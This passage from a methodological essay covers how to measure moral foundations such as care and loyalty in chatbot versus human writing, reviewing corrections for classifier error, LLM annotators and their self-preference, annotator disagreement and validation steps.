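Comparing one model's answers to two prompts, as Simmons did with liberal and conservative identities, removes some of these problems. Both sets of answers share features typical of the model, such as their length and stock openings. If those features cause the same number of mistakes in both sets, they won't create a false difference between them.

A prompt can change a model's vocabulary and style as well as the moral content of its answers. A model writing as a liberal might express care with words like "compassion" and "suffering", while one writing as a conservative might talk about "looking after your own". Suppose that 40% of the answers to each prompt express care, and that a classifier catches 90% of the liberal cases and 60% of the conservative ones. With a specificity of 90% for both, it flags 42% of all the liberal answers and 30% of the conservative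 ones. Moral Foundations Theory predicts more care from liberals, so this false gap would appear to confirm the theory.

In Li and colleagues' study, changing the prompt changed a model's score. They gave the base version of OLMo the same *New Yorker* openings with and without an instruction to continue the story in the same tone and style. The instruction lowered affective charge from 79.0% to 68.9%, but it made almost no difference in the other two story collections. It may have made the *New Yorker* endings calmer, or it may have changed the prose in some other way that affected the classifier. Without human labels for both sets of endings, we can't tell which.

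### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know the error rates, they can solve the equation for q to get the true share:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, proposed this correction for medical tests. In the care example, it gives (0.31 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.30 for human text and (0.425 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.30 for model text, so the false gap disappears.

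Researchers have to estimate the error rates from a validation sample, a set of texts that people have labelled. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, recommend estimating these rates separately for each group, unless there is good reason to think they are equal. The estimates must also apply to the texts under study, and an impossible result can show that they don't. For example, if a classifier flags 15% of a new set of replies and the researcher assumes a specificity of 0.80, the formula gives a negative share.

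Correcting both human and model texts with the error rates for only one of them can widen the false gap. If the researcher corrected the model texts with the rates for human text, the formula would give 46%, and the gap would grow from 11.5 points to 16.4. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to language models that judge other models' answers. Estimating a judge's error rates once and reusing them saves money, but Fiedler shows that the resulting bias grows as J gets smaller. In the biology data, a shared correction favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

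Fiedler recommends comparing J between the groups before applying the same correction to both, but stresses that similar values aren't enough. A sensitivity of 0.80 with a specificity of 0.90 gives the same J as a sensitivity of 0.90 with a specificity of 0.80. If 30% of the texts in each group express care, and each group has a different one of these pairs, the measured rates would differ by 10 percentage points. The comparison also requires labelled texts from each group, which uses up much of the money the researcher hoped to save.

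The correction also adds a lot of uncertainty. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of a group of pregnant women in East Africa tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate.

### Correcting without assuming fixed error rates

Prediction-powered inference doesn't use sensitivity or specificity at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the classifier's average over all the texts and subtract its average error on the labelled ones:

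estimate = average prediction − average of (prediction − human label)

In the care example, the classifier flags 42.5% of the model texts. In the labelled sample, it flags 12.5 percentage points more than the readers do on average, so the corrected estimate is 30%. For human text, subtracting 1 point from 31% also gives 30%.

The method makes no assumptions about how the classifier works or what mistakes it makes. Its basic form does assume that the labelled and unlabelled texts come from the same population, so a comparison needs a random sample of labelled texts from each source. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe versions for some kinds of distribution shift. One of these could in theory use labelled human tweets to correct scores for chatbot replies, but only if readers would label the same wording the same way in both and the researcher knew how much more common each wording is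 in the replies. In practice, nobody knows these relative frequencies, and tweets may contain hardly any examples of some of the chatbot's phrases.

The method saves more labels when the predictions are better. To establish that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labelled images with the method and 449 without it. For a question about income and health insurance, they needed 5,569 labelled records with it and 6,653 without. When the predictions are poor, the original method can do worse than using the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much weight the predictions get.

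*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the uncertainty of each method. The table applies them to the care example, where the true gap is zero, with 10,000 scored texts and 200 randomly chosen labelled texts from each source.

| Method | Average estimated gap | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw classifier output | 11.5 points | ±1.3 |
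| Human labels alone | 0 | ±9.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0 | ±9.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | ±7.3 |
| PPI++ | 0 | ±6.5 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does slightly worse here than ignoring the classifier. It uses the labels only to estimate error rates, although a random sample also shows directly how common care is. The correction is more useful when care is rarer or more common in the labelled texts than in the texts under study, as long as the error rates still apply. These margins are approximate, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that the confidence interval from the 1978 paper performs poorly. Fiedler instead resamples both the labelled and the unlabelled texts.

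These margins are wide, but researchers can still detect large differences. A few hundred labelled sentences from each source could probably confirm a gap as large as the 20 points in the fiction study. Confirming a real difference of only 3 points will take thousands.

### Corrections in a regression

Researchers often want to adjust for topic or length as well, which requires a regression. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for this purpose. The researcher first trains a statistical model on the labelled texts to predict the human label from the classifier's output and other features. Each text then gets a corrected value:

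corrected value = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the prediction, Y is the human label, R is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that the researcher selects the text for labelling. The prediction for a text must come from a model trained without that text's label.

Suppose a reply has a selection probability π of 0.1 and a predicted value g of 0.7, but readers would say it expresses no care. Its corrected value is 0.7 if the researcher doesn't select it and 0.7 + 10 × (0 − 0.7), or −6.3, if the researcher does. Neither number makes sense as a measure of care, but the average over many draws is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × (−6.3), which is 0, the correct label. The researcher can therefore use the corrected values as the outcome in a regression on source, topic and length.

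The method mainly requires that the researcher know π, the probability that a text is chosen for labeling, for every text, and that π never be zero. It then works in large samples even when the classifier's errors differ between human and model text. The researcher can label some kinds of text more often than others, such as replies that the classifier flags, but the whole collection has to be available when the researcher draws the sample. If a new chatbot's replies arrive later, the old labels don't guarantee a valid correction for them.

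Egami and colleagues show that estimates based on automatic labels need correction even when the labels are highly accurate. In one simulation, the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only 40% of the time. The researchers also tested the correction on real datasets with 100 human labels each. On a misinformation dataset, intervals from a language model's labels contained the true share in 0.6% of trials before correction and 96.2% after it. The typical error after correction was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 using the human labels alone. On a toxicity dataset, where the language model was right only 57% of the time, these errors were 4.9 and 5.0 points. The correction made the results trustworthy, but the automatic labels added little information to the human labels.

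The original method covers only outcomes, so it doesn't apply when a researcher wants to know whether caring replies are more persuasive, because the care score is then an explanatory variable. TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose a different correction that handled both outcomes and explanatory variables in their simulations. Researchers rarely correct for misclassification in practice. Of the 48 text-classification studies TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one made a correction.

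All of these methods normally treat the human labels as correct. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) allow for errors in ordinary labels but still treat experts' verdicts as correct. They have experts review a random part of the labelled sample, use the experts' verdicts to correct the ordinary labels, and then use the corrected labels to correct the classifier. When the ordinary labels contained useful information, this reduced the typical error in their tests by 10% to 17% compared with using only the experts' verdicts.

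## Are language models better instruments for scoring model-written text?

An LLM annotator is a general-purpose language model that a researcher prompts to label the moral content of a text. It needs no word list or labelled training examples. If a chatbot tells the woman whose husband monitors her phone that "protecting your peace is reasonable", the researcher can ask a second model whether this reply expresses care, and get a yes or a no. The obvious worry is that one language model would be scoring another's writing, or even its own.

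### How an LLM annotator works

In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared several prompts, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The simplest prompt lists one foundation, and the model answers 1 if the text expresses it and 0 if not, so each text needs five requests. Their preferred prompt lists all five foundations, and the model fills in a 1 or a 0 beside each.

Asking about all five foundations together worked much better than asking about each separately. On Reddit comments, F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. To find out why, Chen and colleagues returned to separate questions but told the model which of the other four foundations it had already found. Scores improved similarly, so the model seems to use its labels for some foundations when judging others. This helps when foundations occur together in the same combinations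 as in human writing. If they combine differently in chatbot advice, the model could label a foundation as present only because it usually appears with another.

Adding definitions of the foundations, labelled examples, a request for reasoning or word lists to the prompt brought no significant gain. One list contained the 88 words that the MFD, MFD 2.0 and eMFD share. Another version of that list added words that appeared where MFD 2.0 was right and the model wrong, and removed words that appeared where the reverse was true. Chen and colleagues also averaged the model's output with that of a simple classifier based on the words in MFD 2.0. That classifier gave "father", which MFD 2.0 lists under authority, a slightly negative weight for authority.

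A yes or a no is coarse, but researchers can often get a finer score. Before a model writes its answer, it assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. Chen and colleagues take the probabilities of "1" and "0" and rescale them:

score = P(1) / (P(0) + P(1))

If P(1) is 0.63 and P(0) is 0.27, the score is 0.70. Some providers don't reveal these probabilities, but a researcher can instead ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's answers, and use the share of yeses as the score. Seven yeses out of ten also give 0.70. Repeated sampling averages out random variation, but it can't correct a consistent mistake, such as always taking stock sympathy for real concern.

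The wording of the prompt can also bias the answers. The MoVa prompt describes the input as "a piece of morality-related text", which could lead the model to find moral content in a neutral reply.

### The case for LLM annotators

A language model can use the whole sentence, so it can usually tell "harmless" from "harmful", which the MFD can't. It can also process a long reply at once. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, accepts 200,000 tokens, while Mformer accepts 510. The researcher can also include the woman's own post in the prompt, so that the model can discount moral words that the chatbot only repeated from her.

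A language model's greatest advantage over a classifier is that adding a category takes only a new line in the prompt. Chen and colleagues tested this with liberty, a foundation psychologists added to the theory later. On the psychologists' short descriptions of moral violations, the prompted GPT-4o-mini scored an F1 of 0.97 for liberty, with one error. On the rules people had written about chatbot replies, it did about as well as two classifiers fine-tuned on that collection. A researcher who thinks "surveillance" or "isolation" deserves its own category in relationship advice could try adding it the same day.

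However, familiar categories may be easier for language models to score. When Chen and colleagues applied the prompt to the seven categories of Morality-as-Cooperation, adding definitions gave the best result on four. They suggest that these categories are more complex than the moral foundations, or that the models saw less material about them in training.

### One model, two verdicts on human writing

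Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, concluded that prompting is inferior to fine-tuning. They prompted five models from Anthropic and OpenAI to label tweets from the MFTC and comments from the Reddit corpus, and they fine-tuned DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, on part of each corpus. DeBERTa had a higher F1 than the prompted models for every foundation on both corpora.

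The reported false-negative rates for the prompted models are 58% to 90%, meaning the models missed that share of the texts expressing a given moral foundation. This range mainly applies to loyalty and sanctity. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 25% of the tweets that expressed care, about the same as DeBERTa.

Much of DeBERTa's lead came from training on the corpus it was tested on. When Skórski and Landowska trained it on the tweets and tested it on the Reddit comments, its lead over the best prompted model fell to 0.06 or less, and disappeared for care and loyalty. When they trained it on the Reddit comments and tested it on the tweets, it still led on four of the five foundations. The comparison may also overstate DeBERTa's lead. For several foundations, its published recall and false-negative rate don't add up to 100%, as they must at a single threshold, so the researchers evidently used different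 thresholds for different measures. The prompted models answered only yes or no, so they had no threshold to adjust.

Skórski and Landowska also tried prompts that pushed the models to find more moral content. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then missed 26% of the Reddit comments that expressed loyalty, down from 58%, but its false alarms rose from 9% to 35% and its F1 fell. Prompt wording therefore works somewhat like a threshold, but one that nobody can set precisely.

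*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), published a month later by the same two researchers, is much more favourable to language models. It compares Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick with nearly 700 human annotators, using more than 250,000 annotations of tweets, Reddit comments and news. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the moral content, while the annotators missed 52.7%. The models' false alarm rate was higher, at 16.1% against 10.1%. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

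Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the Twitter corpus in both studies, with these error rates:

| Foundation | Missed, first study | Missed, second study | False alarms, first study | False alarms, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 25% | 7% | 34% | 36% |
| Fairness | 32% | 9% | 20% | 26% |
| Loyalty | 68% | 20% | 8% | 19% |
| Authority | 58% | 15% | 14% | 25% |
| Sanctity | 65% | 8% | 10% | 12% |

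The prompts differed, but that probably explains only part of the change. Even with the first study's more insistent prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 61% of the tweets labeled as expressing loyalty. The bigger difference is in how the studies labeled tweets. The first study counted a tweet as expressing loyalty if even one annotator said it did. DeBERTa could learn this generous rule from its training labels, but the prompted models had no such labels.

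The second study treats the true label as unknown and estimates it from all the annotators, giving more weight to reliable ones. For each text,

P(care is present) ∝ prevalence × Π P(annotator j's label, if care is present)

A matching formula gives the probability that care is absent. Suppose 20% of texts express care, and each of three annotators has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9. If one annotator says yes and two say no, the odds that care is present are (0.2/0.8) × (0.5/0.1) × (0.5/0.9)², or about 0.39, which is a probability of 28%. In the first study, this text would have counted as expressing care and a model that said no would have been scored as wrong, whereas in the second study that answer would usually be right.

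This is a sensible way to handle stray labels, but the researchers entered the language model as one more annotator, so its answers helped determine the truth it was scored against. If the model in the example has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85, a yes from it raises the probability of care from 28% to 67%, and a no lowers it to 8%. With only a few human labels per text, the model's measured error rates could be considerably lower than its true ones. The method also assumes that a lone dissenter is probably mistaken. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that a classifier can learn the differences between individual annotators, which suggests that some lone labels reflect a real difference in how people read.

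The researchers also looked at posts in which a model found much more moral content than the annotators had, and an independent expert sided with the model in most cases. Some of the published examples are less convincing. In one, a commenter calls it immoral and disrespectful for a therapist to tell a friend what a patient said. Claude labelled the comment with all five foundations, including sanctity on the grounds that it treats confidentiality as sacred, which most readers would probably find far-fetched. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) points out that when a model and a person disagree, either may be wrong, or the text may support both readings.

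The two conclusions are compatible because a prompted model can be better than a typical annotator and still worse than a classifier trained on thousands of labels from the same source. The second study included no such classifier. Its results also suggest that newer models are not always better annotators. On the news passages, GPT-5 mini was less accurate than the three main models, which are older, in nearly every comparison, and it ranked near the middle of the human annotators on three foundations.

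### Prompting against fine-tuning on unfamiliar text

For chatbot replies, performance on unfamiliar kinds of text matters more than performance on familiar ones. Chen and colleagues found that Mformer outperformed GPT-4o-mini with their prompt on the tweets, Reddit comments and news that Mformer was trained on, but did worse on most other kinds of text. On the psychologists' descriptions, GPT-4o-mini had an average AUC of 0.96, against 0.81 for Mformer. On the rules about chatbot replies, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.75 and Mformer 0.70, and on debate arguments the two were nearly equal.

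Fine-tuning didn't reliably help. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 50 or 300 labelled examples, it often did worse on new kinds of text than with the prompt alone. After 30,000 examples it usually beat Mformer, but the prompt alone was still the best method in 12 of 20 comparisons.

Newer classifiers do about as well as that prompt. On five datasets unlike its training data, Fu and Rizoiu's CHARM classifier had a higher AUC than MoVa on two, a lower one on two and the same on one. Fu and Rizoiu also prompted Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, with a direct question, and its AUC was only 0.55 to 0.72 on eight of the nine datasets. So the choice of model and prompt can matter as much as the choice between prompting and fine-tuning. Most of the models used as annotators in these comparisons are several generations old, and current models may well do better.

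### Success on human text may not carry over

A high score on these benchmarks could partly reflect memorisation. Researchers published the psychologists' descriptions in 2015 and the main labelled corpora by 2022, so a language model's training data may have included the texts, perhaps with their labels. The model can't have memorised human labels for newly written chatbot replies.

Chen and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because their benchmarks include model-written passages labelled by crowd workers. In one collection, the workers judged whether a passage supports a moral foundation, opposes it or is unrelated to it. The prompted models agreed with them on 91% of edited versions of model-written paragraphs. In a similar collection for Schwartz's values, agreement was 87% on answers to risky questions. These results are encouraging, and are better evidence than most studies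 offer for a lexicon or classifier. But to compare chatbots with people, a researcher would need the rates of missed cases and false alarms, both on these texts and on human texts about the same subjects.

A study of story morals shows how much the choice of annotator can matter in such a comparison. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected 588 one-line morals that people in 14 countries had written for summaries of novels, and 392 that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for the same stories. The same two models then labelled every moral for Schwartz's values with a MoVa prompt. This is the share of morals in which each found none of the ten values:

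| Annotator | Human morals | Model-written morals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% | 33.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% | 4.7 points |

Both annotators found values more often in the model-written morals, but one found a gap seven times as large as the other did. They gave the same answer to 85% of the individual yes-or-no questions, so the agreement rate alone would not have revealed this difference.

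The shared direction is weaker support than it seems, because the annotators were models that had also written the AI texts. Models may state values more explicitly than people do, or each model may recognise a value more easily when a language model has phrased it. Wu and Piper also removed about 12% of the original human morals because they resembled AI output. People may have written some of these, so removing them could have widened the gap. Wu and Piper had no human labels for the values and caution against treating the models' labels as the truth.

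### Self-preference and shared taste

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output more favourably than it deserves. Most tests of it ask which of two answers is better, which is quite unlike moral labelling. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a closer format, in which 12 models gave a yes or a no on whether an answer met a stated criterion. They looked at answers that failed the criterion and calculated

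ratio = (false alarms on the judge's own answers) / (average false alarms on unrelated models' answers)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. When a program could check the criterion, such as whether a text contained commas, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On computer code, most judges clearly favoured their own work, and GPT-5's ratio was 20. Since a false-alarm rate can't exceed 100%, GPT-5's rate on the failures of unrelated models must have been at most 5%, which helps to explain the large ratio.

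Medical advice is closer to moral content, because many of its criteria are subjective. Here GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, while some judges, including Llama 4 Maverick, scored their own output more harshly than other models' output. Pombal and colleagues had to use a majority vote of five language models as the ground truth, so these ratios are less certain. Criteria about communication produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy. Asking about one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than asking about all of them at once, at least where a program could check the answers.

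A ratio above 1 means the judge has lower specificity on its own text than on other models' text. If a judge wrongly finds care in 10% of other models' uncaring replies and in 15% of its own, and half of all replies express no care, it will overstate its own rate of care relative to theirs by 2.5 percentage points. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a vote among judges from several companies reduced the bias but did not remove it.

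According to *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model in a test on medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias, so the models seem to favour the text itself, whether or not they know who wrote it.

In comparisons between people and chatbots, a preference for model-written text shared by all models would be a bigger problem than each model's preference for its own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. Beyond their general preference for model-written text, the models favoured their own by only 1.9 percentage points, a result consistent with zero. But they chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95%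 of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges a business interest in the question. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier.

If moral labelling works in the same way, an annotator from a different company won't solve the problem, because it would share the same preference. Nobody in these studies measured whether it does work that way. Preferring a product description is a judgment of quality, whereas "this reply expresses care" is supposed to be a neutral description. The risk is probably greatest for labels that sound like praise, because a model that favors polished, sympathetic prose might label it as care more readily than as betrayal.

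Models may also make the same mistakes as one another. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of ethical judgments. The leading models agreed with one another more often (91%) than people did (88%), yet they differed from people in the moral grounds they gave. This is a problem for moral labelling, which involves identifying those grounds. If three models all attribute a reply to care where readers would see fairness, a vote among them will make the wrong label look certain.

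Researchers using more recent models still sometimes check them only against other models. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted the names of values that models had generated. It agreed with a jury of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 90% of the items where the jury was unanimous and 61% of those where it was split. This shows that the labels don't depend much on one company's model when the case is clear, but the comparison doesn't test whether people would agree with them.

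### Which problems remain

For chatbot replies, an LLM annotator is probably better than a word list, but its advantage over the best fine-tuned classifiers is much less certain.

| Problem | Word lists | Fine-tuned classifiers | LLM annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and context | Ignored | Depends on the training examples | Largely solved |
| Long replies | Can score them whole | Often have to split or cut them | Can read them whole |
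| New moral categories | Need a new list | Usually need new labelled texts | Need a new prompt |
| Choice of threshold | Needed for yes-or-no labels | Needed for yes-or-no labels | Partly hidden in the prompt and the model |
| Unequal errors on human and model text | Likely, from style and length | Likely, from unfamiliar prose | Possible, from a shared taste |

Warm prose can mislead all three. Żatuchin cites an experiment in which rewriting both answers in the same style cut models' self-preference by a third to a half, so style evidently affects their judgments too. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found too little agreement on labels of evaluative language to rely on either people or models, and recommends checking an LLM annotator again for each task.

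Unlike word lists, LLM annotators can refuse to score a text. In additional experiments for *Beyond Human Judgment*, a content filter on Microsoft's Azure service rejected about 10% of the tweets as abusive or sexual. The models in the main results lost less than 1% of their texts. Angry human posts are more likely to trigger such a filter than a chatbot's polite replies, and they may contain much of the strongest moral language. If researchers drop the rejected texts, the human writing will look calmer than it was.

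## How could a moral score for model-written text be validated?

To test whether a care score works on a chatbot's replies, people have to read some of the replies and label whether they express care. Validation treats their labels as the standard, but readers often disagree about moral content, and they may be swayed by the same polished prose that misleads the instruments.

### How much readers disagree

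Annotators' agreement on moral labels varies widely between collections. Skorski and Landowska report it as PABAK, a version of kappa adjusted for rare categories. Across the five foundations, PABAK ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 for news passages labelled by crowd workers. Trained annotators agreed more, with scores of 0.52 to 0.71 for tweets and 0.64 to 0.83 for Reddit comments.

PABAK for sanctity on Reddit is high partly because annotators rarely mark it, as with purity in the Twitter corpus. For a yes-or-no label, PABAK is twice the share of agreement minus 1. If two annotators each marked sanctity in a random 5% of the texts, they would agree on 90.5% of the texts, so PABAK would be 0.81 even though their ordinary kappa would be 0. Most of the ordinary kappas reported in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) are low.

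Agreement also depends on the subject and the procedure. In *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), which covers Chinese social media, kappa was high for about half of the topics, possibly because those topics are explicitly moral, and lower for the rest. In *MFTCXplain*, Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) had two people label each Portuguese tweet. Kappa was above 0.6 in every category when calculated after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings about the categories, but a kappa calculated afterward doesn't measure how much two new readers would agree.

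Some disagreement between annotators depends on who is reading. *Learning Moral Diversity* used individual labels from the MFTC to train a BERT classifier that adjusts its predictions to each annotator. Its average F1 on those labels was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for a version that ignored the annotator's identity. For purity, F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.73. Knowing the annotator would not have helped this much if the disagreements were just careless mistakes.

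But annotators may differ for reasons other than their moral views. A simpler version of the classifier adjusted only for each annotator's general tendency to use a label. It did about as well with counts of how often each person had used each label as it did with learned adjustments, so some annotators may just mark moral content more readily than others. Some groups of annotators also never labelled the same tweets, so the classifier may have learned partly from differences in what each group saw.

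### Majority labels or individual views

When annotators disagree, the usual solution is to take a majority vote. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) describes work in which researchers instead keep each annotator's labels or record the distribution of labels. These researchers argue that a single combined label is inadequate when the disagreements are important or when it misrepresents the opinions of the wider population.

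The choice can reverse a comparison between chatbots and people. Suppose that 40% of readers would find care in any given reply from a chatbot. Suppose also that 80% of readers would find care in half of the human replies, and none would find it in the other half. With three randomly chosen annotators per reply, the expected results are:

| Measure of care | Chatbot replies | Human replies |
|---|---|---|
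| Average share of readers who see care | 40% | 40% |
| Replies in which at least two of three see it | 35% | 45% |
| Replies in which at least one of three sees it | 78% | 50% |

People look more caring than the chatbot by majority vote, but less caring under the one-annotator rule that Nguyen and colleagues used for Mformer. The rules measure different things, so researchers should choose one before they see the results. The average share is the safest choice for comparing sources because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of annotators, whereas under the one-annotator rule, adding annotators makes care look more common.

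Researchers can keep each annotator's labels without using a classifier that models individual annotators. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, the version that best predicted individual labels was much worse than ordinary BERT at predicting the combined labels.

### Style can sway readers too

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 286 American adults to compare ten pairs of short passages. Each passage explained why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair and a university student wrote the other. The researchers chose the best answers from 68 students but used GPT-4's first answer each time.

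Participants first compared the passages on ten qualities, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They preferred GPT-4's passages on seven, including intelligence, trustworthiness and virtue, and showed no significant preference on compassion, emotion or bias. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. Four in five participants were right more than half the time.

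A response in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to style. Its abstract summarises the original experiment but doesn't describe a new test. Aharoni and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply.

Their data do not rule out this explanation. They limited GPT-4 to 600 characters, corrected the grammar and removed phrases such as "In my opinion", but GPT-4's passages were still about 25% longer on average. When participants could choose from a list of differences between the passages, 70% selected word choice and 70% selected length. The preference for GPT-4's passages was strongest for intelligence and rationality, which formal prose can suggest. However, it was also larger for acts such as robbery than for breaches of etiquette, which style alone would not obviously explain. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge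 that style and content may be hard to separate, because readers use word choice to infer meaning.

A better test would swap the styles of the two passages and keep their arguments. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* takes a step in this direction. It compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*, after giving GPT-4 one of his replies as an example. But one example may not make the two styles indistinguishable.

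Readers may also judge a text by who they think wrote it. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed 153 people justifications for choices in moral dilemmas and everyday decisions, written by humans and two GPT-3.5 models. Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time for one model's set and 71% for the other's. They agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whatever the true source. Yet in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, they agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones.

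Garcia and colleagues interpret the first result as a bias against AI. But participants judged both the source and the content of each answer, so some may have guessed "human" because they agreed with it. Length, typos and first-person pronouns predicted their guesses but weren't associated with agreement. Readers can still guess the source when a validation study hides it.

### Good reasoning and moral content

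These experiments asked people to judge how good the texts were, but validating a moral score requires people to identify the moral concerns the texts express. In the passages about the robbery, the student wrote that the robber "hurt an innocent man", while GPT-4 mentioned a "right to safety and personal autonomy". A reader could prefer GPT-4's reasoning and still find concern about harm in both. Readers could also recognize that an argument clearly expresses loyalty even if they think it is terrible.

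The two tasks are easy to confuse because tests of moral reasoning also check which considerations a text contains. For MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas, philosophers listed what a good analysis of each case should include, and a language model checks chatbots' analyses against the lists. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write such lists. GPT-5.4's lists covered 88% of the content of the philosophers' lists, but its ordinary analyses scored only 68% against the philosophers' lists.

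The first figure may be too high, since a language model judged the matches and even a small Llama model reached 86%. Still, a model can evidently leave out considerations that it would list if asked, so Zhu and Lazar reasonably conclude that ordinary answers can understate what a model knows. But anyone measuring the moral content of an answer should count the omitted considerations as absent.

Expert standards can also be faulty. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's rule that criteria be general. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

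### People judging news summaries

Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) had people judge moral language in model outputs directly. Their paper, *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, asks whether AI summaries preserve the moral framing of news articles, meaning the moral judgments that a journalist's wording and quotations convey. They used 400 articles in which people had already marked the morally loaded words, and kept 60 for testing.

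Llama 3 70B, Command R+ and DeepSeek R1 summarised these articles in up to 200 words, using five prompting methods. The researchers chose Llama's summaries for human evaluation because they scored best on automatic quality measures. Two crowd workers read each article, highlighted the passages they considered morally framed, and rated how well each summary preserved them. Eight media and communication experts each rated the summaries of three articles and explained their ratings.

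| Prompting method | Moral words kept | Crowd rating (1–5) | Expert rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a summary | 5.85 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| Also ask the model to preserve the moral framing | 6.49 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| Have the model list the moral words, then keep them | 7.31 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Supply a list from a trained classifier | 8.75 | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| Supply the list from human annotators | 10.02 | 3.33 | 3.71 |

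The crowd rated the summaries from the last two methods significantly higher than the others. The experts rated only the plain summaries significantly lower than the rest, but they covered just 24 articles. Summaries based on the annotators' list preserved the most moral words, yet neither group rated them significantly differently from those based on the classifier's list.

Liscio and colleagues found no significant correlation between the automatic measures and the crowd's ratings when they compared individual articles, and they conclude that judging moral framing requires people. They are probably right, but the missing correlation is only moderate evidence, because two ratings per article are noisy and could hide a real relationship. Word counts do seem to contain some information, since the two methods that kept the most moral words also had the highest average crowd ratings in the table.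 A count may therefore help compare prompts but be of little use for judging any one summary.

The experts also noticed that some summaries added moral language to neutral parts of an article. Such additions accounted for 23% of their coded comments on summaries where the model had made its own list, but only 2% on those based on the classifier's list. The count of preserved words couldn't detect these additions, because it covered only moral words from the article. The crd workers would miss them too, since they rated only passages they had highlighted as moral. Researchers validating a score should therefore ask readers about the whole output.

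This study doesn't validate scores for particular moral foundations, because the people judging the summaries didn't label which foundations each summary expressed. It also doesn't include human-written summaries, so it can't show whether an instrument makes the same mistakes on both kinds of text.

### A validation procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to compare care and loyalty in relationship advice from chatbots and people. They could validate their instrument in these steps:

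1. Define the target. It might be the average share of adult readers in Britain who would say that a reply expresses each concern. The instructions should say whether quotations, refusals and denials of harm count.

2. Sample the actual outputs from every model and task in the study. The 600-sentence check on model-written fiction, for example, revealed a problem with one model that a check of another would have missed. Replies to the same prompt tend to be similar, so 500 prompts with one reply each are more informative than 50 prompts with ten.

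3. Add human replies to the same posts, preferably from before chatbots became common. Both sets should keep their natural length, because shortening a reply could remove the advice.

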